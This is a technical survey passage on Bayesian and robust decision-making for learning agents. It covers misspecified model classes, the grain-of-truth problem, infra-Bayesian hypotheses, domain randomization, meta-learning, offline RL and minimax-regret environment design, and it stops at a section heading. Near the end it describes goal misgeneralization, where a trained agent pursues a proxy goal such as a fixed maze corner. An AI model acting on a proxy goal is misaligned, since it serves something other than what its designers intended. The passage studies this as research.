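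Each creak multiplies the odds of "broken" by 3, and each silent gust halves them. With equal numbers of both, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 for every two gusts. After 100 gusts, a robot that started with equal weights favours "broken", the wrong answer, by more than 600 million to one. It takes the road and has a regret of 0.5. An inspection would correct the mistake, but the robot is now too sure of the result to think one is worth the lost step.

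The general rule uses *relative entropy*, which measures how far a model μ′ is from the true environment μ:

average under μ of ln(μ(x) ÷ μ′(x))

where x is one observation. If the observations are independent, the logarithm of the odds between two models changes on average by the difference of their relative entropies. The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of the closer model, and in a finite class the posterior concentrates on the closest member whatever positive weights it started with. Here the distances are 0.02 for "broken" and 0.22 for "sound". Starting with a set of priors doesn't help if the robot updates each one by Bayes' rule. A prior of 0.9 on "sound" ends up almost as close to zero as a prior of 0.5.

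The posterior may also never settle. If the real bridge creaks in about 38.7% of gusts, the two models are equally far from the truth, and the logarithm of the odds moves randomly with no trend. The swings grow with the square root of the number of gusts. After 10,000 gusts, there is about a 96% chance that the robot is at least 99% certain of one answer or the other, and the answer it favors will switch infinitely often. The supermartingale argument showed that the true environment's weight doesn't go to zero when that environment is in the class, but it gives no such guarantee for any member of a class that leaves the true environment out.

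Relative entropy does not depend on reward, so the model that predicts best may still lead to poor actions. Suppose the robot has a camera, and one model predicts the ripples on the water better than another by 0.01 nats per frame. After 1,000 frames, this advantage alone multiplies the odds in favor of the first model by about 22,000, even if only the second is right about the bridge.

Closeness between the model and the true environment guarantees good behaviour if it holds under every policy. If no event's probability differs between the two by more than δ under any policy, then each policy's value differs by at most δ, so the best policy for the model has a regret of at most 2δ in the true environment. The robot's experience at the riverbank doesn't provide this guarantee, because it concerns only creaks. "Broken" predicts the creaks well but is completely wrong about what happens to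 a robot that crosses.

### Other agents and the grain of truth

A designer can add an environment with a loose handrail to the class. Adding one with a second agent that reasons in the same way as the first is much harder, because each agent then has to predict an agent that is predicting it.

A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to the policies the other agents actually follow. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if every player in a repeated game has such a prior and maximizes average value, play approaches an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching policies. This condition is hard to meet because the class of policies the prior covers must also contain the best responses to beliefs about that class.

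*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of policies that contains the best response to any prior over it. Two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma forever, and each assumes that the other will cooperate until some fixed step or until its partner defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The best response has the same form. But if the agents also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

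Adding the missing policy may not help, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. Adding agent 1's policy to the class that agent 2 considers changes agent 2's beliefs and therefore its best policy. That new policy may be missing from agent 1's class, and adding it changes agent 1's policy again. AIXI has the same problem. Its class contains environments that programs can approximate with increasing accuracy, but AIXI is harder to compute than any of them, so a world containing a second AIXI is outside the first one's class.

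Leike and colleagues solved the problem in theory with reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves query the oracle. A program might query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output the opposite of what the answer indicates. Either definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random with equal probabilities, which makes both outputs equally likely. A consistent oracle exists because it can randomize in this way. The resulting class contains every computable policy and policies that are mixture-optimal for priors over the class.

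A program can also approximate one such oracle, but it can never determine how close its current answer is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* extends the construction from binary symbols to separate sets of actions and percepts.

Agents that must also learn the rules of the game need more than a grain of truth, because averaging agents may stop exploring too soon. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson-sampling agents explore enough to approach an ε-Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable game of this kind. As before, though, they may make an irreversible mistake before they learn.

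### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent is also part of its own world. AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the environment, so it has no beliefs about the physical process that produces them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct alternative, *joint AIXI*, which treats the whole history, including the agent's own actions, as the output of one unknown program.

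The class contains no program for joint AIXI's own policy, so the agent's history comes from a process outside the class. Wyeth and Hutter show that learning can then fail even in a trivial environment where the reward at each step, 0 or 1, copies the action. For some action sequences, the mixture never reliably learns the copying rule, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct rewards falls to zero. Under ordinary AIXI's mixture, that probability never falls below the prior weight of the copying environment.

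Mathematicians construct these sequences to defeat the mixture, and joint AIXI might never choose such actions. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that the failure disappears in deterministic environments if the agent rescales its predictions at each step to sum to one. So their result shows a gap in the guarantees but doesn't prove that joint AIXI behaves badly in practice.

Meulemans and colleagues develop the joint approach much further. Their *embedded Bayesian agent* has beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. This agent treats its own actions as evidence about the environment, as joint AIXI does but AIXI does not. Suppose it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. An agent that treats the copy's move as independent of its own move will defect, because defecting yields more reward whatever the copy does.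 The embedded agent cooperates because it regards its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

To give such agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues define a *reflective universal inductor*, a mixture over programs that can query the mixture's own predictions, and prove that a consistent one exists. Unlike reflective oracles, it requires all agents to share one prior. It also limits how many queries each agent can make per action, so agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. But when a program never produces an answer, the inductor leaves out the corresponding probability, which a reflective oracle may assign arbitrarily.

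Both constructions assume unlimited computation. A real agent has to store its model in a small part of the world it is modelling, and that world also contains other agents that may be as complicated as it is. So its class will almost certainly not contain a complete description of the world.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

If an agent can't describe its environment completely, it can use a partial description. "The bridge is sound, whatever the wind, the handrail and the other robots do" describes a set of environments, including the one with the loose handrail. The agent doesn't need to know which environment in the set is the true one, or even be able to compute that environment, as long as it can calculate the lowest value over the set.

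*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) proposed a theory of learning with such hypotheses. The theory averages over ordinary probabilistic uncertainty and takes the worst case over *Knightian uncertainty*, where there are no grounds for assigning probabilities. Diffractor and Kosoy now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* as an introduction, because their own notation is out of date.

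The basic object is a scaled measure with an offset. It consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b, with λ and b at least zero in the simplest version. If a plan earns the return f, which depends on the history, the object gives it the value

λ × (average of f under μ) + b

A hypothesis is a set of these objects, and the value of a plan is its lowest value under any member of the set. An ordinary set of priors is the special case in which every scale starts at 1 and every offset starts at 0.

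An agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. If it has good grounds for assigning probabilities to them, it takes every possible combination of one member from each hypothesis and averages the members in each combination, weighted by those probabilities. If it doesn't, it takes the union of the sets and judges each policy by the worst member of any hypothesis. It can also nest these operations, for example by averaging over the arms' payoffs while assuming the worst about whether the casino is honest.

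The scale and the offset become important when the agent observes something:

1. It removes from each μ the histories that the observation has ruled out, without rescaling what remains.
2. It calculates what its plan would have earned on the removed histories, weighted by their probabilities, and adds this to the offset.
3. It shifts and rescales the whole set so that a return of 0 in every history is worth 0 and a return of 1 in every history is worth 1.

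In the urn problem where yellow pays 1, let r be the probability of red. After "not yellow", each prior keeps its weight of 1/3 on black and r on red, and yellow's contribution of 2/3 − r moves into the offset. A bet on black is then worth 1/3 + 2/3 − r = 1 − r, which is at least 7/12. A bet on red is worth r + 2/3 − r = 2/3 whatever r is. These worst-case values are the same as before the announcement, so the agent still bets on red. The third step changes them to 4/9 and 5/9 but can't change which is larger.

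When yellow pays 0, the offsets stay at zero and the agent still prefers black. The update therefore keeps both plans without enlarging the original set or discarding the fact that a third of the balls are black. But the agent has to remember what yellow would have paid, which is the dependence on events that can no longer happen that Hanany and Klibanoff found to be necessary. If the set has only one member, the offset makes no difference after the third step, and the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

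### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, such as bandits. A set of scaled measures may be infinite, but only its corners are needed to find the minimum. The first two steps of the update are linear and create no new corners, so the agent can store and update a short list of corners.

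As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single measure in four ordinary two-armed bandits. Its choices and regret matched a Bayesian agent's exactly.

In the next test, the first arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret can reach 0.3 per step, against 0.5 for an agent that always chooses the first arm. But the Bayesian agents it was compared with were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing here, by design, because even if the first arm gave more reward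 for a million steps, its probability of reward could fall as soon as the agent switched to it.

Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor's forecast of the agent's policy affects the reward. The agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1. The opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one is better when α is above 0.55. The agent made the best choice at every level of accuracy. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so its success came mainly from evaluating whole policies rather than from assuming the worst.

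The most informative experiment combined learning with a possible trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of giving −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent averaged over the arms' rewards but assigned no probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents in the table chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

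| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on "risky" | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on "risky" | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on "risky" | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling with the wrong prior had a median regret of 595.2, hardly better than the third agent's. When most worlds were safe, though, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, which was 99 times that of the Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 per step, so this regret means that the agent chose that arm about 99 times.

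The advantage in risky worlds also depends on how wrong the Bayesian prior is. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm in these worlds loses about 10 on average through catastrophes, while the arm's higher payoff gains only 0.4. A Bayesian agent that had identified the better-paying arm would therefore avoid it if the agent put more than about 4% weight on "risky". The prior of 1% is below this threshold, but a prior of 10% or 50% would probably have made the agent just as cautious.

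Aryal and colleagues present the theory as a way to handle a true environment that is missing from the agent's class, but this experiment doesn't test that. Every agent's class included both safe and risky worlds, and only the weights were wrong. A direct test would resemble the loose handrail case, using a world that none of the Bayesian agent's models describes but that satisfies one of the infra-Bayesian agent's partial descriptions.

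The implementation is also far from handling the problems that motivated it. It works only with small sets of hypotheses and doesn't plan over several steps, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. Aryal and colleagues list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and multi-step decisions as future work.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

AIXI's class already includes some partial descriptions, which are programs that predict percepts up to some point and then run forever without producing another one. No algorithm can find and remove all such programs, so the mixture's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than one.

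The usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proposes instead that the program leaves the rest of the future unspecified. The program then represents the set of all probability distributions that complete its predictions, and the agent can evaluate a plan by its lowest expected utility over this set.

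If rewards are never negative and can be zero, both interpretations give the same values, because the worst possible continuation is zero reward forever. AIXI's standard value is therefore already a lower expected value over a set of distributions. The interpretations differ if zero is not a possible reward. In one example, the agent can take a reward of 1 at every step, or try for a reward of 2 with a 50% risk at each step that the predictions end before it arrives. Successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

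Always taking the reward of 1 has a value of 1. Always trying for the reward of 2 has a value of only 2/3 if the end of the predictions means death. If it means ignorance, trying for 2 has a value of 4/3, because the agent still expects at least 1, the lowest reward, at every later step. The agent's best choice depends on how its designer interprets a program that stops making predictions.

The ignorance interpretation has the technical advantage that a program can approximate its values from below for a wide range of utility functions, which isn't always possible under the death interpretation. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. An agent could instead ignore the programs that have stopped and rescale the remaining predictions to sum to one, the same step that lets joint AIXI learn deterministic environments.

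## What does training on many simulated or learned environments optimize?

Computing the mixture-optimal policy from an explicit prior is usually too hard, so robot designers generally train a neural network in a simulator instead. No simulator matches the real world exactly, so many designers vary the simulator's settings, such as friction or the appearance of objects, from one training episode to the next. Roboticists call this *domain randomization*.

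Each episode starts with a random draw of an environment ν, with some probability w(ν). The policy π acts in that environment, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high returns more likely. The average return over many episodes approaches

Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

which is the value of π in the Bayes mixture. The distribution that supplies the settings therefore acts as a prior, even if nobody chose it to represent a belief. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, define the method in this way, with equal weights on all the simulated environments.

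If 80% of the simulated bridges are sound, a perfectly trained robot crosses without inspecting, because that share is above the threshold of 2/3. Longer training doesn't change this, but lowering the share to 60% does.

A designer can easily set such weights without noticing. Suppose a friction coefficient could be anywhere between 0.01 and 1. If the simulator draws it uniformly, about 9% of episodes have friction below 0.1. If it draws the logarithm uniformly, half do. Both choices look neutral, but they train different policies. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, says that the details of the randomization are crucial but that researchers rarely discuss them.

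### What the average guarantees in the real environment

Chen, Hu and colleagues measure success by the *sim-to-real gap*, the trained policy's regret in the real environment. They assume that the real environment is one of M simulated ones and that training finds the best policy for the mixture. If some policy has regret of at most C in every simulated environment, the trained policy has regret of at most MC in the real one. This bound is Hutter's value-difference lemma with a prior weight of 1/M on the real environment.

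They then construct a suitable comparison policy for Markov decision processes in which the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. Over H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the trained policy's total regret is at most of order

D √(M³ H log(MH))

Ignoring constants, with ten environments and D = 5, this bound allows a regret of 0.63 per step over a million steps and 0.07 over a hundred million. If the environments differ clearly enough for the agent to tell them apart, the total regret grows only with the cube of log H. Without the condition on D, the regret can grow in proportion to H. As with the self-optimizing policies, averaging does not protect against traps.

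When the settings vary continuously, the simulator never draws the real environment exactly, so the 1/w factor depends on the probability of drawing an environment close to it. This probability can be tiny. If ten independent settings each have a 10% chance of being close enough, all ten are close in one episode out of ten billion. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) concludes that the designer needs strong prior knowledge of the real environment to choose the distribution well, whereas training against the worst simulated environment does not depend on this choice.

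### Why memory matters

These guarantees apply to policies that can use the whole history. A policy that uses only the current state has to act the same way in that state in every environment.

For example, suppose the robot is drifting off the road, and its steering may be wired backwards. If x is its distance from the centre line and u is the steering command, the next distance is

1.1x + u if the wiring is correct, or 1.1x − u if it is reversed

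A memoryless rule might set u = −kx for some fixed number k. To keep the robot on the road, k must be between 0.1 and 2.1 if the wiring is correct, and between −2.1 and −0.1 if it is reversed. Whichever k the designer picks, the drift grows by at least 10% per step in one of the two cases. A robot with memory can steer once, see which way it moves, and know the wiring from then on.

*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) studies sets of linear systems like this. No fixed linear rule can stabilize every system in such a set, but a controller that uses a short record of the past can. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) found that policies with memory also coped with more variation during training than memoryless ones and transferred better to the physical robot.

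Memory isn't useful in every randomized simulator, though. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measured how much knowing the hidden setting improves prediction of the next state when the current state and action are already known. They collected 5,000 episodes of random actions in each of several small environments. In one, a hidden wind pushed the agent across a grid. Knowing the wind would improve the prediction by 0.87 nats per step when averaged evenly over all the interior positions, but by only 0.08 at the positions the agent actually visited.

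Part of the reason is that the agent spent much of its time against walls, where the wind couldn't move it. The larger part is that its position already showed which way the wind had been blowing. When Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent to a random position every two steps, the improvement rose to 0.72. So if a model that infers hidden settings does no better than a simpler one on such a benchmark, the cause may be the benchmark. The study covers only one-step prediction under random actions, and a trained policy would visit different states.

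### Making the belief part of the state

The history grows at every step, but an agent doesn't need all of it to act optimally in the mixture. It needs the current state s and its belief b, the posterior weights on the environments. A *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* treats the pair (s, b) as a single state, as *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. After action a, the probability that the next state is s′ is

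Σ b(ν) P(s′ | s, a, ν)

and Bayes' rule determines the next belief. If the environments in the class are ordinary MDPs, the combined process is one too, and its best policy is the mixture-optimal policy.

This makes information part of the ordinary calculation of value. At the river, inspecting changes a belief of 0.5 to 1 or 0 with equal probability. The best values at those two beliefs average 0.75, and the step lost to inspecting reduces this to the 0.6 found earlier.

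The belief can also be much more compact than the history. In a bandit with two arms that each give a reward of 0 or 1, the agent only needs to count each arm's successes and failures. After 20 pulls, there are about a trillion possible histories but only 1,771 possible sets of counts. For most realistic classes of environments, no such short summary is known, and exact planning is infeasible.

### Learning to act like a Bayesian

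*Meta-learning* trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. In the version that relies on memory, the network's weights stay fixed after training, and everything it learns about a new task is stored in its changing internal state. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this can produce mixture-optimal behaviour without anyone programming Bayes' rule. The training loop has four steps:

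1. Reset the network's memory and draw an environment from the training distribution.
2. Let the network act for an episode, with its memory carried from step to step.
3. Record the reward, without telling the network which environment it was in.
4. After a batch of episodes, adjust the weights to increase the average reward.

Suppose 1,000 training episodes contain equal numbers of sound and broken bridges. With the creaking probabilities used earlier, about 100 of the sound bridges and 300 of the broken ones creak. The network receives the same input in all 400 cases, so it has to respond in the same way. Training therefore favours whatever works best when a quarter of the bridges are sound, which is the posterior weight that Bayes' rule gives to a sound bridge after a creak.

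The training target matters as much as the sampling of environments. Ortega and colleagues describe a second method, which trains the network to imitate an expert who knows the environment. An expert who knows the bridge's condition never inspects it, so a network that imitates the expert perfectly never inspects it either. This network behaves like the Thompson-sampling robot described earlier, whereas a network trained on reward can learn to inspect.

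The argument assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training finds it. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested these assumptions on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits whose optimal behaviour they could calculate. They trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, on episodes of 20 steps. Across ten training runs per task, the trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones.

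Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with those of the optimal agent. They could translate a network's state into the optimal agent's state and recover nearly the same outputs, but the reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the networks stored unnecessary details. For example, an optimal predictor is in the same state after "heads, tails, heads" as after "tails, heads, heads", while a network may still store the order.

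*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports that RL², an early method of this kind, reached the optimum on simple bandits but did very poorly on harder tasks, which involved simulated walking and robot arms. On those tasks, its performance rose slightly at the start of training and then hardly improved. Training on a mixture defines what the network should maximize but doesn't ensure that the network learns to maximize it.

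More recent work has tried to improve the agent's internal beliefs. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) added modules that learn to predict the agent's future inputs. In a two-armed bandit, the resulting network's internal states were closer to the optimal beliefs than those of RL², although RL² already behaved close to optimally.

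### Does in-context learning sample from a posterior?

Many newer agents use transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They adapt by reading a record of past actions and rewards, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a transformer trained to do this outperformed two standard Q-learning agents that received the same data about a new task. The transformer had already learned regularities from related tasks, such as which action undoes another, so the comparison mostly shows the value of a good prior.

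The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a well-known method, learns to predict the best action from a record of past interactions. This is essentially Ortega and colleagues' imitation method, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it should become a Thompson sampler. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does in practice by checking for two properties that every posterior sampler must have.

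The first is that the order of the evidence should not matter. If an arm paid out three times in ten pulls, the order of the payouts gives no further information about the arm, so the agent's action probabilities should stay the same when the record is reordered.

The second property is that an agent should not expect its own beliefs to drift in a particular direction. When the robot listens for a creak, for example, the probability-weighted average of its two possible new beliefs is its current belief of 0.5. To test this, Chen, Du and colleagues built two variants of the transformer that also predict rewards, let them generate imaginary continuations, and checked whether the average action probabilities afterwards matched the current ones.

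The transformers failed both tests in all three kinds of bandit, even when their regret stayed close to Thompson sampling's. Forcing the network to ignore the order of the record did not remove the violations. A statistical test can detect a deviation too small to affect the reward much, so the networks can still perform well on familiar tasks. But the failures mean a designer can't assume that theorems about posterior sampling apply to these networks, especially on unfamiliar tasks, where low regret in training is no evidence that they do.

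Researchers now apply the same training to language models that act as agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt at a task separately, so it doesn't reward an agent for exploring in one attempt to do better in the next. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains an agent to maximize its total reward over several attempts and lets it use feedback from earlier ones. On Minesweeper, this training led to more varied play and a higher success rate than ordinary reinforcement learning.

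*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains an agent on games including Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on different games, including Mastermind and mazes. This tests generalization as well as Bayesian adaptation. A prior that contains only the training games gives Mastermind no weight, so the guarantees for the mixture don't cover it.

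### When limited training hides part of the task

A prior limited to the training tasks also causes problems when the new tasks come from the same source as the old ones. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map that shows exactly where they are, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours that method. If it then reads only 90% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would have been better.

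The map fully determines where the otters are, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense. But many different rules for reading maps fit the training data, and the robot doesn't know which is right. Ghosh and colleagues treat each possible rule as a separate MDP. They imagine that the true MDP is drawn from the posterior at the start of a test episode, and that the agent never sees which one was drawn. They call this an *epistemic POMDP*, a problem that is partially observable because of the agent's lack of knowledge. If the prior is right, a policy's average value in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected value at test time. This average is again taken over a Bayes mixture, here of all the environments that fit the training data.

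Their second example is a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and must name its category. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and tries again with the same picture. A correct guess ends the episode. The agent can learn the right answer for every training picture, so the best policy on those pictures is always to give the learned answer. On a new picture, that policy gives its top guess and, if that guess is wrong, repeats it at every later step.

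Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture has an 80% chance of being a shirt, 15% of being a coat and 5% of being a dress.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always give the top guess | Unlimited |
| Guess each label with its own probability | 2 |
| Best strategy without memory | 1.27 |
| Try the labels in order of probability | 0.25 |

The first strategy fails because it has a 20% chance of never finishing. The last one is optimal but requires the agent to remember what it has already tried. Without memory, the agent should guess at random, choosing each label with probability proportional to the square root of its probability of being correct. If it guesses label y with probability q(y), and y is correct with probability p(y), it makes 1/q(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average when y is correct. The overall average, Σ p(y)/q(y) − 1, is smallest when q(y) is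 proportional to √p(y).

Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learning agent on this game and compared it with versions that guessed randomly or eliminated labels after a mistake. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the standard agent did worst on new ones. A designer therefore cannot tell from good training performance which agent will cope with its own mistakes.

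They also prove that the best policy for the epistemic POMDP may take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible environments. Inspecting the bridge is such an action, so an algorithm that only chooses among the best policies for each possible environment would never choose it.

Their practical algorithm, LEEP, approximates the posterior by resampling the training levels:

1. Draw several overlapping sets of training levels at random.
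2. Train a separate policy on each set.
3. Combine the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescaling.
4. During training, penalize each policy for differing from the combined one.

The combined policy chooses more randomly where its members disagree. With four policies and 200 training levels, LEEP did better on new levels than PPO, a standard algorithm, in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new mazes fell below that of the untrained policy it started from, while LEEP's did not. LEEP has no memory, so it can randomize after a mistake but can't rule out options it has already tried. Ghosh and colleagues call it a crude approximation.

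### Learning a world from fixed data

Many applications have no simulator, only a record of past behaviour. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy from such a record without further contact with the real environment. One approach is to learn a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state and reward, and then train the policy inside it. The model may be wrong about actions that are rare or missing in the data, and training the policy for high reward will tend to exploit these errors.

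The usual protection is to make uncertain actions less attractive:

1. Train several models on the same data. Their disagreement about an action serves as a measure of uncertainty.
2. Starting from recorded states, simulate the policy for a few steps.
3. Subtract a penalty λ times the disagreement from each simulated reward.
4. Train the policy on the reduced rewards, together with the real data.

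Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, relate such penalties to robust MDPs, which plan for the worst model that fits the data. Their own algorithm, NEUBAY, maximizes the average over the models instead:

1. Train 100 models on the data.
2. For each simulated run, draw one model at random and keep it for the whole run.
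3. Start from a recorded history and let a policy with memory act until the episode ends or the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data.
4. Train the policy on a mixture of simulated and real data, with no penalty for disagreement.

The second step is essential to the mixture. Some earlier methods draw a new model at every time step, like tossing a new coin for the bridge each time, so remembering what it has seen doesn't help the policy.

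A two-armed bandit problem shows how the two approaches differ. The data contain only pulls of the first arm, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the cautious policy always chooses this arm. The averaging policy briefly tries the second arm and then stays with whichever seems better. Over 100 pulls, it earns slightly less than the cautious policy if the second arm is worse and much more if the second arm is much better.

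In larger problems, removing the penalty leads to overestimation when simulations are short, because they rely heavily on the network's estimate of the value after the last simulated step, which is often too high. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but only 0.08 after 256. Longer simulations therefore reduce the overestimation, provided the model stays accurate. NEUBAY typically simulates 64 to 512 steps. When Ni, Derman and colleagues made it stop simulations at a much lower level of disagreement, its average score on 12 walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

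They also varied the penalty and removed the memory. The table gives average scores on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The hand and maze averages leave out tasks on which the algorithm scored zero.

| Tasks | No penalty | λ = 0.2 | λ = 5 | No penalty, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 59.8 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
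| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| Maze (4) | 43.2 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

A heavy penalty lowered the average everywhere, while a light one made little difference on the first group. This comparison somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because the other settings were the ones that worked best for that version. Memory was vital in the mazes but did not help on the NeoRL tasks.

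NEUBAY averaged lower than the strongest rival methods, most of which use penalties or similar caution, on all four groups of tasks. The gap was small on the D4RL walking and running tasks (80.1 against 83.6) and large in the full set of mazes (28.8 against 64.9). But NEUBAY set the best score so far on 7 of the 33 datasets, and the pattern of its wins fits the bandit example. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour and 5 of 7 with mediocre but fairly varied behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 with mediocre behaviour and little variety. On one of these, adding a penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8.

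All these scores somewhat overstate how well offline learning performs, because Ni, Derman and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. A designer with only the recorded data can't do this.

Which approach is better also depends on whether the policy will keep learning after training. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that penalties suit a policy that will never change, but that a policy that will keep learning should keep uncertain actions available. If training reduces an action's probability almost to zero, the agent may never try it again, even if it is good. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) extends the averaging approach to several agents, which learn a joint policy in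 worlds drawn from such a set of models.

Trying an uncertain action does little harm in a bandit, but at a broken bridge it could destroy the robot. Ni, Derman and colleagues suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical. However, a penalty works only if the models' predictions differ. If the recorded robot always took the road, the data don't cover the bridge, so the models' predictions about it depend on how the networks generalize. All 100 might predict that it is sound. The penalty for crossing would then be zero, and inspecting the bridge first would not raise the averaging policy's predicted return.

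## Does training against worst-case regret prevent learning the wrong goal?

An agent can predict its environment well and still learn to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of its training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner earns almost as much reward as one that looks for the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else after training, the first mouse still navigates the maze well, but it goes to an empty corner. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as though it had a *proxy goal*, one that required the same behaviour as the intended goal in most of its training.

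Training on a fixed distribution gives the informative 1% of mazes only 1% of the weight, but minimax regret doesn't weight mazes by how common they are. The corner-seeking mouse has high regret in any maze where it could have reached the cheese and didn't, so its worst-case regret is high however rare those mazes are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training for low worst-case regret therefore prevents goal misgeneralization.

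### Letting an adversary choose the levels

The usual way to train a neural network for low worst-case regret is *unsupervised environment design*. The designer supplies a simulator with free settings, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Each choice of settings is an environment, called a *level*. An algorithm called the *adversary* searches for levels where the current policy has high regret, the policy trains on them, and the search repeats.

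*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced this framework and matched each way of choosing levels to a decision rule. Domain randomization corresponds to averaging, an adversary that minimizes the policy's reward corresponds to maximin value, and an adversary that maximizes the policy's regret corresponds to minimax regret.

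In a maze task, an adversary that minimizes reward tends to wall in the goal, which leaves the policy nothing to learn. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so a regret-maximizing adversary avoids it. Dennis and colleagues also prove a guarantee for tasks where every outcome is either a success or a failure and the reward gap between the two is larger than the variation within either. If some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, minimax regret selects a policy that does the same.

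### PAIRED, robust level replay and ACCEL

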